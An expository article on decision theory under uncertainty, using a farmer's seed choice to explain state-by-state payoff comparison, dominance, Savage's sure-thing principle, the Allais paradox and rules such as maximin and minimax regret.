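# Ranking safer choices without known probabilities by comparing payoffs state by state

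## Payoff tables, beliefs and the states where two actions differ

Decision theory studies how people choose, and how they ought to choose, when the result depends on things outside their control. Most of its standard tools need probabilities. For example, someone deciding whether to insure a house first estimates the chance of a fire. One part of the field studies what can be concluded without probabilities, by listing what each of two options would pay in every possible state of the world and comparing the lists. If one option never pays less than the other and sometimes pays more, it *dominates*, and no estimate of likelihood could make the other the better choice. More often, each option pays more in some states. The lists then support weaker conclusions, such as which option would become more appealing if the chooser came to dislike risk more. This is roughly what the economists Marilyn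 Pease and Mark Whitmeyer mean when they call one action "safer than" another.

Most of the vocabulary comes from the statistician Leonard Savage. *The Foundations of Statistics* (Savage 1972, a revised edition of a 1954 book) defines a *state* as a description of the world "leaving no relevant aspect undescribed". A *consequence* is anything that may happen to the person, and an *act* (called an *action* below) is a rule that assigns one consequence to each state. In Savage's example, a cook has broken five good eggs into a bowl and must decide what to do with a sixth, which may be rotten. Breaking it into the bowl gives a six-egg omelet if the egg is good and no omelet if it is rotten. Breaking it into a saucer first gives a six-egg omelet if it is good and a five-egg omelet if it is rotten, with a saucer to wash either way. Throwing it out guarantees a five-egg omelet but may waste a good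 egg. Savage treats two acts as the same if they have the same consequences in every state.

When the cook is also unsure of an act's consequences, Savage adds states to the table. For example, the cook may not know whether one bad egg spoils an omelet. The egg may be good or bad, and the answer to that question may be yes or no, so there are four states, and in each of them every act has a single result. The table needs only enough states for every cell to hold one entry.

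Suppose a farmer must choose seed before knowing whether the year will be dry, normal or wet. Each entry in the payoff table is the total money she will have at the end of the year, in some unit.

| | Dry year | Normal year | Wet year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardy seed (*a*) | 40 | 50 | 60 |
| High-yield seed (*b*) | 10 | 50 | 100 |

Each row is an action and each column a state. The usual way of reasoning from such a table requires two conditions, both of which Bradley (2014) traces to Savage in *Decision Theory*, a philosopher's introduction to the field. The choice must not influence which state comes about, and a consequence must be worth the same in every state. The farmer's choice meets the first condition, since seed does not bring rain. The second may not hold. If food and fodder prices jump in a drought, a payoff of 40 in a dry year buys less than 40 in a wet one, and the entries need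 correcting before the actions are compared.

### Beliefs, utility and risk aversion

A *belief* assigns a probability to each state, with the probabilities adding up to one. It turns each row of the payoff table into a *lottery*, a probability distribution over payoffs. If the farmer puts 0.3 on dry, 0.4 on normal and 0.3 on wet, the hardy seed becomes a lottery with an average payoff of 50 and the high-yield seed one with an average of 53. A different belief turns the same rows into different lotteries. *Playing It Safe* (Pease and Whitmeyer, 2026) starts from the observation that the older theory of risk compares lotteries and so needs a belief first, whereas in many problems people can write down only the payoffs.

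The average payoff in money is a poor guide to choice for most people. Daniel Bernoulli argued in 1738 that an extra ducat is worth less to a person the richer he is, so a rich man might sensibly pay 9,000 ducats for an even chance at 20,000, but a pauper should not. A *utility function*, *u*, gives the value of each amount of money to the chooser. Here *u* always increases with money, since more money is better. The *expected utility* of an action is the average of the utilities of its payoffs, each weighted by the probability of its state. According to expected utility theory, a rational chooser takes the action with the highest expected utility.

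The shape of *u* represents the chooser's attitude to risk. If each extra unit of money adds no more utility than the one before, *u* is *concave* and the chooser is risk averse. If each unit adds the same utility, the chooser is *risk neutral* and cares only about average money. For example, suppose *u* is the square root, which is concave. An even chance of 10 or 100 then has an average payoff of 55 but an expected utility of about 6.58, the same as a sure payoff of about 43, so the chooser would prefer a sure 45 to the gamble. At the belief above, a risk-neutral farmer sows high-yield seed, which has an expected payoff of 53 against 50 for hardy seed. A farmer with the same belief but square-root utility sows hardy seed, which has an expected utility of 7.05 against 6.78 for high-yield seed.

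### Why ties cancel

The three columns of the table play different parts. In the dry year *a* pays more, so dry is an *a-better* state. Wet is a *b-better* state. In the normal year both seeds pay 50, which makes it a *tie*. To see what the split is good for, write out the expected utility of each seed and subtract:

p(dry) × [u(40) − u(10)] + p(normal) × [u(50) − u(50)] + p(wet) × [u(60) − u(100)]

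The middle bracket is zero whatever the utility function and whatever the chance of a normal year. The last bracket is negative, so move it across. The farmer likes *a* at least as much as *b* exactly when

p(dry) × [u(40) − u(10)] ≥ p(wet) × [u(100) − u(60)]

The same steps work for any two actions and any finite number of states. Each action's total is the sum of its utility gains over the other action in the states where it does better, with each gain weighted by the state's probability. An expected-utility chooser likes *a* at least as much as *b* when *a*'s total is at least as large as *b*'s. States where the two actions tie don't affect either total.

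For the risk-neutral farmer, the brackets are amounts of money, 30 and 40. She chooses the hardy seed when 30 × p(dry) is at least 40 × p(wet), or equivalently when the odds of wet to dry are at most 30/40. The probability of a normal year does not appear in this condition. With probabilities of 0.4 for dry, 0.3 for normal and 0.3 for wet, both seeds average 49. With 0.2 for dry, 0.65 for normal and 0.15 for wet, both average 49.5. These are *indifference beliefs*, at which she values the two actions equally. If a forecaster tells her that a normal year is now far more likely but the odds of wet to dry are unchanged, she has no reason to switch seed, though the choice now matters less.

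Each possible belief can be drawn as a point in a triangle whose corners stand for certainty of a dry, a normal and a wet year. The indifference beliefs form a straight line from the normal corner, where the seeds tie, to the point on the dry–wet edge where the probability of wet is 30/(30 + 40), or 3/7. The *belief set* of *a* over *b* contains this line and everything on its dry side, which together are all the beliefs at which the farmer likes *a* at least as much as *b*. For the square-root farmer, the gains are about 3.16 in the dry year and 2.25 in the wet one, so her odds threshold is 1.40 instead of 0.75, and her line meets the dry–wet edge where wet has probability 0.58. Her line still starts at the normal corner, but the belief set of the hardy seed is larger. With more states the diagram needs more dimensions, but the boundary stays flat because the condition is linear in the probabilities.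 If one side has several states, however, a single odds ratio is not enough. A severe drought and a mild one may favour the hardy seed by different amounts, so each gain needs its own weight.

Subtracting payoffs state by state and then weighting the differences by probability is also a decision rule, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) credits to Mark Colyvan under the name relative expected utility. It always agrees with ordinary expected utility when there are finitely many states, but when there are infinitely many it can also rank some actions that have no expected utility. For example, the Pasadena game is a coin-tossing gamble whose payoffs alternate between gains and losses of growing size, so the sum that defines its expected value depends on the order in which the terms are added. The Altadena game is the same gamble with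 one dollar added to every payoff. Neither game has an expected value, but Colyvan's rule ranks Altadena higher because it pays a dollar more in every state.

### Three ways to lack probabilities

People say "without probabilities" about quite different situations, and the technical terms do little to distinguish them. In 1957 Luce and Raiffa sorted decisions into those under certainty, risk and uncertainty. Bradley uses "uncertainty" for a chooser who can judge for herself how probable the states are, and "ignorance" for one who knows nothing about them. He warns that authors draw these lines in different places. The economist Frank Knight, writing in 1921, used "uncertain" in almost the opposite way, for a quantity whose probability distribution is unknown. Because usage varies, it is safer to ask who lacks which information.

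Sometimes the chooser has a belief about the states, but an observer does not know it. The farmer maximises expected utility given her belief, while the merchant who sells her seed may know the payoffs very well from trial plots but not what she believes. *How to Make an Action Attractive* (Pease and Whitmeyer, 2024) studies a policymaker in this position who wants to make a recommended action, such as not smoking, more appealing to people whose beliefs are hidden and whose utility functions are known only to be increasing and concave. An insurance seller is in a similar position, since he sets the payoffs by writing the contract but cannot see what his customers expect. The observer wants conclusions that hold whatever the chooser believes.

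In other cases the chooser herself holds more than one probability distribution. Bewley (2002), in *Knightian decision theory. Part I*, which first circulated in 1986, describes a person who has a set of distributions and prefers one option to another only if it has the higher expected value under every distribution in the set. Suppose the risk-neutral farmer is sure that a normal year has probability 0.4, but is sure only that the probability of a dry year is between 0.3 and 0.4. If a dry year has probability 0.3, the high-yield seed has the higher expected value, 53 against 50. If it has probability 0.4, the hardy seed does, 48 against 44. Under Bewley's rule she therefore prefers neither. Bewley also assumes inertia, meaning that she stays with the status quo unless she prefers something else to it, so she sows whatever she had already planned to sow. Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler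 proposed judging each option by its lowest expected utility over the same set. The lowest is 48 for the hardy seed and 44 for the high-yield seed, so the farmer chooses the hardy seed.

Daniel Ellsberg's urn experiment is the best-known evidence that people behave as if they had no single belief. The urn holds 90 balls, of which 30 are red and the other 60 are black and yellow in unknown proportion. Most people would rather bet on red than on black to win $100, but would rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow" for the same prize. Within each pair, both bets pay the same if the ball is yellow, so by the argument above the choice should depend only on whether red or black is more likely. The first preference then implies that red is more likely than black, and the second implies the opposite.

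Finally, a chooser may have no belief at all, not even a vague one. The Stanford Encyclopedia's survey treats this "complete ignorance" separately from sets of probabilities, because the rules meant for it use only payoffs. One such rule is to choose the option whose worst payoff is highest. A conclusion that holds at each individual belief also holds throughout any set of beliefs, so it applies to both the seed merchant and Bewley's farmer. But a result of the form "at any belief where you like *a*, you will go on liking it" does not apply to someone with no belief, unless one argues that she ought to behave as though she had one.

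### What a ranking may use

Rules for comparing two rows also differ in how much of the table they read.

| Kind of information | In the farmer's case |
|---|---|
| Order of payoffs within a state | dry 40 over 10, normal a tie, wet 100 over 60 |
| Order of payoffs across states | 10, 40, 50, 60, 100 from worst to best |
| Size of differences | 30 in the dry year, 40 in the wet year |
| Probabilities | for instance, wet less likely than dry, or odds of 3 to 4 |

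Sorting the states into a-better, b-better and ties requires only an order on the payoffs within each state. Money in a wet year need not be comparable with money in a dry one. Fargier and Perny (2013), in *Qualitative Models for Decision Under Uncertainty without the Commensurability Assumption*, state this restriction as an axiom, under which preference between two acts may depend only on which one does better in each state and on how the chooser compares the likelihood of events.

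If the wet-year payoffs change from 60 and 100 to 5 and 30, hardy seed still pays more in the dry year and less in the wet one. But the lowest payoff in the table now belongs to hardy seed, so it is less obviously the cautious choice. A ranking based only on comparisons within each state would be the same for both tables, so reflecting the change also requires comparing payoffs across states.

Comparing the sizes of payoff differences requires even more information than ranking the outcomes. An entry on expected utility in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a walker deciding whether to take an umbrella when the chance of rain is 0.6. Getting wet is worst, carrying the umbrella is in the middle, and being dry with free hands is best. With utilities of 0, 5 and 10, she should take it, since the expected gain from rain is 5 × 0.6 = 3 and the expected loss from sunshine is 5 ×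 0.4 = 2. With utilities of 2, 4 and 8, which put the outcomes in the same order, the figures are 1.2 and 1.6, so she should leave it at home. At a given chance of rain, the choice depends on the ratio of the gaps between utilities. Adding a constant to every utility or multiplying them all by the same positive number leaves that ratio unchanged, so neither can change the choice.

The farmer can sometimes choose knowing only which of the two extreme years is likelier. If wet is at least as likely as dry, the odds of wet to dry are at least 1. This is above the risk-neutral farmer's threshold of 0.75, so she sows high-yield seed. If dry is likelier, the odds could fall on either side of 0.75, so she needs a closer estimate. The square-root farmer's threshold is 1.40, so she sows hardy seed if dry is likelier but needs a closer estimate if wet is likelier.

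## Dominance and Savage's sure-thing principle, 1950s

To choose between hardy and high-yield seed, the farmer needs some idea of how likely a wet year is compared with a dry one. Other choices do not require even that. Suppose the merchant also stocks two newer versions of the hardy seed, with these payoffs:

| | Dry year | Normal year | Wet year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardy seed | 40 | 50 | 60 |
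| Improved hardy seed | 40 | 55 | 60 |
| Treated hardy seed | 45 | 55 | 65 |

The improved seed never pays less than the hardy seed and pays more in a normal year. It *weakly dominates* the hardy seed, meaning that it pays at least as much in every state and more in at least one. The treated seed *strictly dominates* the hardy seed, because it pays more in every state. It only weakly dominates the improved seed, because the two tie in a normal year. Here, "dominance" alone means weak dominance.

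The case for comparing actions state by state is strongest in a table like this one. A farmer who sows treated seed ends the year with more money than she would have with the hardy seed, whatever the weather. The merchant can recommend the treated seed without knowing what weather she expects or how she feels about risk.

### Dominance holds at every belief

The proof uses the same subtraction that made ties cancel. For any two actions *a* and *b*, the expected utility of *a* minus the expected utility of *b* is the sum, over all states *s*, of

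p(s) × [u(a(s)) − u(b(s))]

where a(s) and b(s) are the payoffs in state *s*. If *a* dominates *b*, then a(s) is at least b(s) in every state. Utility increases with money, so no bracket is negative. No probability is negative either, so the sum cannot be. A dominating action therefore has at least as high an expected utility under every belief and every increasing utility function. The proof does not assume that the utility function is concave, so the conclusion holds for people who enjoy gambling as well as for the risk averse.

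If *a* strictly dominates *b*, every bracket is positive. Some state must have a positive probability, so *a* is strictly better. If *a* only weakly dominates *b*, it is strictly better when the chooser assigns a positive probability to a state where it pays more. A farmer who is certain that the year will not be normal has no reason to prefer the improved seed to the hardy seed.

The result also holds if money is worth more in some states than in others. Each bracket compares two payoffs in the same state, so the argument holds even with a different utility function for each state, as long as more money is always better. The farmer can therefore choose treated seed without correcting the table for drought prices.

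The converse is also true. Suppose someone whose utility increases with money likes *a* at least as much as *b* at every belief, including certainty of each state. If she is certain of a dry year, the expected utility of each action is the utility of its dry-year payoff, so *a* must pay at least as much as *b* in a dry year. The same argument works for every other state, so *a* pays at least as much everywhere. If she also strictly prefers *a* at some belief, the two actions cannot tie in every state, and *a* dominates *b*. It follows that if one person with an increasing utility function likes *a* at least as much as *b* at every belief, so does everyone else with such a function.

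If *b* pays more in some state, a person who is sufficiently confident of that state will prefer *b*, even without being certain of it. But if we also rule out such near-certain beliefs, the converse can fail, because a person may prefer one option at every remaining belief even though it does not dominate the other. For example, the square-root farmer sows hardy seed at every belief on which a dry year is likelier than a wet one, although hardy seed does not dominate high-yield seed.

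### The businessman and the election

Savage applied similar reasoning to events that leave a lot undecided. In a passage of his 1954 book, which an anthology reprinted as *The sure-thing principle* (Savage, 1988), a businessman is considering buying some property before a presidential election. He decides that he would buy if he knew the Republican candidate would win, and that he would also buy if he knew the Democratic candidate would win. So he decides to buy without knowing who will win. Savage admitted that people can settle a decision this way "all too seldom", but he thought hardly any other principle of choice was as widely accepted.

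Savage's general statement has a weak part and a strict part. If a person would not prefer *f* to *g* whether he knew that an event had happened or knew that it had not, then he does not prefer *f* to *g*. If he would also definitely prefer *g* in one of the two cases, and does not regard that case as virtually impossible, then he definitely prefers *g* to *f*. The exception for virtually impossible cases corresponds to the one for zero-probability states in weak dominance.

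This *sure-thing principle* goes further than dominance between payoffs. A Republican victory does not determine what the property will be worth, so for each election result the businessman has to compare two uncertain prospects, which he can do only if he already has preferences between such prospects.

Savage used the sure-thing principle to motivate two formal postulates, P2 and P3, rather than adopting it as an axiom. His theory starts from preferences between acts, and he had not defined "knowing" that an event happened, or regarding it as impossible, in terms of those preferences. Many later writers use "sure-thing principle" to mean P2 alone, but Dietrich, Staras and Sugden (2020), in *Savage's response to Allais as Broomean reasoning*, point out that for Savage the informal principle was part of the justification for P2.

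Under P2, a preference between two actions does not depend on what happens in states where both have the same consequences. If the farmer prefers hardy to high-yield seed when both pay 50 in a normal year, she must still prefer it when both pay 200 or nothing in a normal year, as long as the payoffs in other years stay the same. Anyone who maximises expected utility satisfies P2, because a shared payoff adds the same amount to the expected utility of both actions. Savage instead assumed P2 and a handful of other postulates, and derived expected utility from them.

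Under P3, a person who prefers receiving *x* for certain to receiving *y* for certain must also prefer *x* to *y* as the consequence in any particular event, with everything outside the event unchanged. The requirement does not cover *null* events, which he considers so unlikely that changing their consequences never affects his preferences. With money, P3 requires little more than preferring a larger sum in every state. It is more demanding when the consequences are goods. The farmer may prefer a load of hay to a drainage pump in a dry year and the pump in a wet one, which violates P3. One remedy is to describe the consequences more fully, for example as "hay when the pasture has failed". Baccelli and Hartmann (2023), in *The Sure-Thing Principle*, note that one can dispute whether rationality requires P3.

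Their main results relate P2 and P3 to dominance. They assume that preferences are transitive and complete, meaning that the person can compare any two acts. P3 is then equivalent to dominance between consequences, which says that *a* is at least as good as *b* overall if its consequence is at least as good in every event, and strictly better if its consequence is also better in some non-null event. The proof changes one event at a time. The treated seed pays 45, 55 and 65 in dry, normal and wet years. Lowering the dry-year payoff to 40, then the normal-year payoff to 50, and then the wet-year payoff to 60 gives the payoffs of the hardy seed. P3 implies that no step makes the farmer better off, and that each one makes her worse off unless she regards that kind of year as null. By transitivity, she prefers the treated seed. The argument doesn't use probabilities, expected utility or P2.

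P2 is equivalent to a similar condition on events within which the payoffs may still vary. Suppose that, for each event in turn, the person likes having *a*'s payoffs there at least as much as *b*'s when both actions have the same payoffs everywhere else. Then he likes *a* at least as much as *b* overall. The proof again replaces *a*'s payoffs with *b*'s one event at a time. The proof needs P2 because the payoffs outside the event change along the way, and a preference formed with one set of outside payoffs has to hold with the next.

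In some cases the businessman needs both P2 and P3. Baccelli and Hartmann add an independent candidate to the election. Suppose that if the Republican wins, buying has a definite result that the businessman likes at least as much as the result of not buying. He would rather not have bought if the Democrat wins, and would rather have bought if the independent wins, so neither action is better in every case. Suppose he has also worked out that buying is at least as good as not buying when the same unrelated venture replaces both actions if the Republican wins. He can then conclude that buying is at least as good overall, which neither postulate would justify alone.

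Some decision rules satisfy only the weak half of dominance. Suppose the farmer judges each seed by its lowest expected utility, as Gilboa and Schmeidler proposed, and her set contains every possible belief. The hardy and improved seeds then have the same lowest expected utility, 40, so she is indifferent between them, even though the improved seed does better in a normal year and no worse in other years.

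### When the action changes the odds

All of this assumes that the choice has no influence on which state comes about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* describes a student who is wondering whether to study for an exam. If he is going to pass, he reasons, studying is wasted effort, and if he is going to fail, it is also wasted effort. So he decides not to study. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* puts utilities and probabilities on the same problem:

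| | Pass | Fail |
|---|---|---|
| Study | 1 (probability 0.9) | −8 (probability 0.1) |
| Don't study | 5 (probability 0.2) | −2 (probability 0.8) |

Not studying is better by 4 if the student passes and by 6 if the student fails. But the expected utility of studying is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−8) = 0.1, while the expected utility of not studying is 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × (−2) = −0.6, so the student should study. The proof of dominance doesn't apply here because it multiplies each difference in utility by a single probability for that state, and studying raises the chance of passing from 0.2 to 0.9.

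One repair is to choose states that the student cannot influence. If studying never causes a student to fail, there are three possibilities, and the probabilities above determine how likely each one is:

| | Passes either way (0.2) | Passes only by studying (0.7) | Fails either way (0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study | 1 | 1 | −8 |
| Don't study | 5 | −2 | −2 |

The expected utilities are still 0.1 and −0.6, but neither action dominates now. Studying is better by 3 in the middle state, which is the most likely one. The first table counted this state as "pass" or "fail" depending on what the student did.

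The philosopher Richard Jeffrey applied the same objection to Savage's businessman. The computer scientist Judea Pearl quotes Jeffrey's version in *The Sure-Thing Principle* (2016). In it, the election is for mayor, and the businessman believes that buying the property would improve the Democrat's chances. Pearl adds that the businessman might expect a Democratic mayor to be a disaster for the city. Suppose that if the Republican wins, buying is worth 10 to him and not buying is worth 8, and that if the Democrat wins, buying is worth −8 and not buying −10. He would buy if he knew the result, whichever it was. But if buying raises the Democrat's chances from 0.3 to 0.6, the expected utility is −0.8 for buying and 2.6 for not buying. Jeffrey proposed applying the sure-thing principle only when the states are independent of the acts. In *The Sure Thing Principle* (1982), he argued that both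 it and the dominance principle are acceptable only with qualifications of this sort.

A choice's influence on which state occurs can be harder to spot. Pearl credits the mathematician Colin Blyth with the first counterexample to the sure-thing principle, a guessing game that can be based on any data in which a trend reverses when the groups are combined. Suppose a hospital has one file of patients who took a drug and another of patients who did not. A player chooses a file, draws a patient from it at random and wins a dollar if that patient recovered.

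| | Mild cases | Severe cases | All patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Took the drug | 80% recovered | 20% recovered | 74% recovered |
| Did not take it | 90% recovered | 30% recovered | 36% recovered |

The overall figures differ so much because 90% of the patients who took the drug had mild cases, compared with 10% of those who did not. A player who knew she would draw a mild case would prefer to draw from the patients who did not take the drug, and so would a player who knew she would draw a severe one. A player who knows neither should draw from those who did take it. Blyth recalled that Savage was concerned at first but later denied that the game was a counterexample. Pearl thinks it is one, and that the principle fails here for the same reason as in the mayoral election, because choosing which group to draw from changes the chance of drawing a mild case.

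Pearl also considers Jeffrey's restriction too strong. In his view, the states only have to be *causally* independent of the acts, so that each event would have the same probability whichever act the person performed. States and acts may still be statistically related. For example, people who seek a treatment may differ in sex or education from people who do not, even though the treatment changes neither.

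The two conditions give different results in Newcomb's problem. A closed box contains either £1,000,000 or nothing, and a transparent one contains £1,000. A person may take the closed box or both boxes. The night before, a very reliable predictor put the million in the closed box only if she predicted that the person would leave the transparent one. The contents are already settled, so dominance applies under the causal condition, and taking both boxes is better by £1,000 in either state. Dominance does not apply under the statistical condition, because the choice is strong evidence about what the closed box contains. If the person is 95% confident in the prediction and cares only about money, the textbook's expected payoffs are £950,000 for one box and £51,000 for two. Philosophers have disagreed about the answer for more than fifty years.

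Correlation between an act and a state can cause trouble for dominance reasoning even when the act doesn't influence the state. *The Sure Thing Principle Leads to Instability* describes a time traveller who wants to save the library of Alexandria but knows from history books that it burned. One of two generals has orders to start the fire. Whichever general she stops, she can infer that the other had the orders, which is evidence that she should have stopped him instead. The farmer avoids these problems because her choice of seed neither brings rain nor gives her evidence of it.

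### Allais's lottery tickets

The French economist Maurice Allais raised a different objection, which applies even when the act has no effect on the states. During a lunch break at a conference in Paris in May 1952, he asked Savage to choose between two gambles, and then between two others. Savage later set the gambles out as a lottery with 100 equally likely tickets:

| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
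|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| Gamble 2 | $0 | $2,500,000 | $500,000 |
| Gamble 3 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $0 |
| Gamble 4 | $0 | $2,500,000 | $0 |

Savage preferred Gamble 1 to Gamble 2, and Gamble 4 to Gamble 3. Many people do the same, but this combination violates P2. Gambles 1 and 2 tie on tickets 12–100, and so do Gambles 3 and 4. On the first eleven tickets, Gamble 3 is identical to Gamble 1 and Gamble 4 is identical to Gamble 2. Only the common payoff on the other 89 tickets has changed, from $500,000 to nothing, and P2 does not allow that to reverse a preference. In terms of expected utility, Gamble 1 beats Gamble 2 when

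1 × [u(500,000) − u(0)] > 10 × [u(2,500,000) − u(500,000)]

and Gamble 3 beats Gamble 4 under exactly the same condition. No utility function gives Savage's first answers.

*The Allais paradox* (Mongin, 2019) reports that 46% of responses to this problem in Allais's own 1952 survey violated expected utility. In five later studies, published between 1968 and 1979, the share ranged from 27% to 61%, and Mongin considers the lower part of that range, up to 42%, more representative. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Descriptive Decision Theory* (2017) gives a slightly different tally for one of these studies, by Slovic and Tversky, in which 17 of 29 subjects (59%) gave Allais's answers. The samples were small, but the violations are unlikely to be careless mistakes, because people choose Gambles 1 and 4 much more often than Gambles 2 and 3.

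Savage decided that his own answers had been wrong. He reasoned that if the draw produces a ticket from 12 to 100, it makes no difference which gamble he chose in either situation. So he should think only about tickets 1–11, where both situations offer the same choice between a certain $500,000 and ten chances in eleven of winning $2,500,000. He preferred the certain $500,000, and therefore switched from Gamble 4 to Gamble 3. He wrote that in doing so "I have corrected an error".

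Allais denied that there was an error. Mongin finds two arguments for this position in Allais's writings. The first is that a very prudent person may reasonably give special weight to a guaranteed fortune, which only Gamble 1 offers. Gambles 3 and 4 are both likely to pay nothing, so the same person may accept a slightly smaller chance of a much larger prize. The second is that people should not evaluate the chances in a gamble in isolation from each other. On this view, the value of eleven chances of winning $500,000 depends on whether the other 89 tickets pay the same amount or nothing.

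The disagreement is over the last column of Savage's table. The table makes the two situations look alike by drawing attention away from that column, which Allais thought could matter. MacCrimmon and Larsson found violations even when none of the gambles was certain, which suggests that certainty is not the whole explanation. Their experiments favour Allais's second argument as a description of how people choose, but do not show that people are right to choose that way.

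One way to defend P2 is to redescribe the payoffs. Someone who draws ticket 1 after choosing Gamble 2 has passed up a certain fortune and may regret it deeply, but someone who draws it after choosing Gamble 4 has passed up only an 11% chance of one. If "$0 with regret" and "$0" are different consequences, the first eleven tickets no longer match across the two situations, and Allais's choices do not violate P2. The drawback is that a table of money payoffs no longer contains everything that matters to the choice.

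Another defence divides the lottery into two stages. The first stage reveals only whether the winning ticket is between 1 and 11. If it is, the person chooses between $500,000 and a ten-in-eleven chance of $2,500,000. Someone with Allais's preferences may plan to gamble in the second situation, yet want the sure $500,000 once she learns that the winning ticket is between 1 and 11, since she would choose it if this were her only decision. Defenders of expected utility consider this change irrational, because they hold that a rational person carries out her plans and ignores prizes she can no longer win. The economist Mark Machina replied in 1989 that these principles are not all sound. For instance, a person who has run an 89% risk of getting nothing need not choose afterwards as though she had never run it.

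Mongin concludes that Allais's two arguments give genuine reasons for the disputed choices and show that those choices are not irrational, but do not show that expected utility is irrational. Dietrich and colleagues find that Savage reasoned coherently when he changed his mind, correcting what he himself saw as an error, but that this does not allow an outside expert to identify errors in anyone else's choices. P2 therefore seems best treated as a substantive assumption about the chooser. Any conclusion that depends on ignoring states where the options tie holds for people who satisfy P2, and may fail for people whose preferences do not fit expected utility.

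Allais's choices violate the sure-thing principle but not dominance. Neither gamble in either pair dominates the other, since one is better on ticket 1 and the other on tickets 2–11. Allais's own short definition of rationality even required people to respect a form of dominance called *stochastic dominance*, which holds between two lotteries when, for every amount of money, one gives at least as high a chance as the other of winning that amount or more. An action that dominates another state by state also stochastically dominates it, whatever the probabilities.

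### Back to the farmer

Hardy seed pays 30 more than high-yield seed in a dry year and 40 less in a wet one, so neither seed dominates the other. The converse proved earlier implies that no ranking of the two can hold at every belief. Any farmer who prefers more money to less would sow hardy seed if she were certain of a dry year and high-yield seed if she were certain of a wet one, so the businessman's question does not settle her choice. P2 allows her to ignore the normal year, but it does not determine how she should weigh a dry year against a wet one.

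Conflicts like this are the usual case, especially when there are many states. Suppose that in each state, each of two actions is equally likely to be the one that pays more, independently of the other states. With three states, one action is better in all of them in one case out of four, and with ten states, in one case out of 512. If the farmer had a third seed, a mixture of the other two might dominate it even when neither did alone, but a mixture cannot settle the choice between only two seeds.

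If the government promised 30 in drought relief to anyone who had sown high-yield seed, that seed would pay 40, 50 and 100, and would dominate the hardy seed. Without such a change in the payoffs, she needs either some information about the weather or a rule that goes beyond dominance, such as choosing the seed whose worst payoff is higher.

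## Rules for choosing without probabilities when neither action dominates, 1950 to 1979

The *maximin* rule ranks actions by their worst payoffs. The statistician Abraham Wald made it central to his theory of statistical decisions, published as a book in 1950. In 1951 Savage and the economist Leonid Hurwicz each proposed an alternative. A much older rule, which treats every state as equally likely, goes back to Jacob Bernoulli and Laplace. None of the four requires a belief about the states. Luce and Raiffa (1957) compare all four in *Games and Decisions*. They state the rules in utilities, but a risk-neutral farmer can use her money payoffs directly.

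| Rule | Hardy seed (40, 50, 60) | High-yield seed (10, 50, 100) | She sows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximin: highest worst payoff | 40 | 10 | Hardy |
| Minimax regret: smallest largest regret | 40 | 30 | High-yield |
| Hurwicz: weight *w* on the worst payoff, the rest on the best | 60 − 20*w* | 100 − 90*w* | Hardy if *w* is above 4/7 |
| Equal weights: highest average payoff | 50 | 53.3 | High-yield |

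### The four rules

Maximin makes sense in a game against an opponent who gains what the player loses, since such an opponent will look for the move that hurts most. This reason doesn't apply when the states are natural events such as the weather. Luce and Raiffa compare an option that pays 0 in one state and 100 in the other with an option that pays 1 in both. A maximin chooser takes the sure 1. She would still take the sure option if it paid 0.00001 and the other paid 0 or a million. Luce and Raiffa add that extreme caution may be sensible for someone who knows nothing about the states.

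*Regret* in a state is the best payoff available there minus the payoff the chooser gets. A farmer who sowed high-yield seed has a regret of 30 after a dry year, and one who sowed hardy seed has a regret of 40 after a wet year. Neither seed brings regret in a normal year. Under *minimax regret* she picks the seed whose largest regret is smaller. Savage is the usual source for this rule, though Sinn (1980) also credits Niehans (1948). If the farmer can divide her land, she follows the rule by sowing 3/7 of it with hardy seed and 4/7 with high-yield seed. Her regret is then about 17 in either a dry or a wet year, and any other division makes one of the two larger.

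Hurwicz thought it arbitrary to look only at the worst payoff, so his rule scores an action by a weighted average of its worst and best payoffs. A weight of 1 on the worst payoff gives maximin, and a weight of 0 gives *maximax*, which looks only at the best. Luce and Raiffa suggest finding a person's weight by asking what sure amount she considers just as good as an option that pays 1 in one state and nothing in the other. If she says 0.4, her weight on the worst payoff is 0.6, slightly above the 4/7 at which she switches to hardy seed.

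The equal-weights rule rests on the *principle of insufficient reason*, under which the chooser should treat states as equally likely if nothing suggests that one is likelier than another. Sinn defends the principle as filling a gap in Savage's theory, which requires people to form probabilities but doesn't specify which ones.

Three of these rules depend on the farmer's utility function. With square-root utility, the equal-weights averages are 7.05 for hardy seed and 6.74 for high-yield seed, and the largest regrets are 2.25 and 3.16, so both rules now favour hardy seed. The Hurwicz threshold falls from 0.57 to 0.42. Maximin gives the same answer for every increasing utility function because it uses only the order of the payoffs.

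### Milnor's requirements

The rules disagree even on a table with two rows and three columns, so the natural next step was to ask what a good rule should satisfy. The mathematician John Milnor did this soon after finishing his undergraduate degree. Milnor (1951), in *Games Against Nature*, first a RAND memorandum and then a book chapter in 1954, studied the four rules through ten axioms. All four rules meet six of them. They rank every pair of actions without cycles. The labels of the actions and states make no difference, which Milnor calls symmetry. An action that pays more in every state ranks higher. Small changes in payoffs cause no sudden reversals, the unit and zero point of utility do not matter, and neither does the arrival of an action that an existing one dominates. The remaining four axioms separate the rules:

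| Axiom | Equal weights | Maximin | Hurwicz | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Column linearity: a bonus paid in one state, whatever the choice, changes nothing | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Row adjunction: a new action does not change the ranking of the old ones | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Column duplication: listing a state twice changes nothing | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Convexity: a coin toss between two equally good actions is no worse than either | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

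Suppose the government pays every farmer 100 after any year that is not wet, whichever seed she has sown. The payoffs become 140, 150 and 60 for hardy seed and 110, 150 and 100 for high-yield seed. The maximin farmer now compares 60 with 100 and switches to high-yield seed, as does a Hurwicz farmer who had chosen hardy seed. Yet the differences between the seeds are still 30 in a dry year and 40 in a wet one. Equal weights and Savage's regret rule depend only on these differences, so their choices stay the same, which is an advantage of Savage's rule over maximin.

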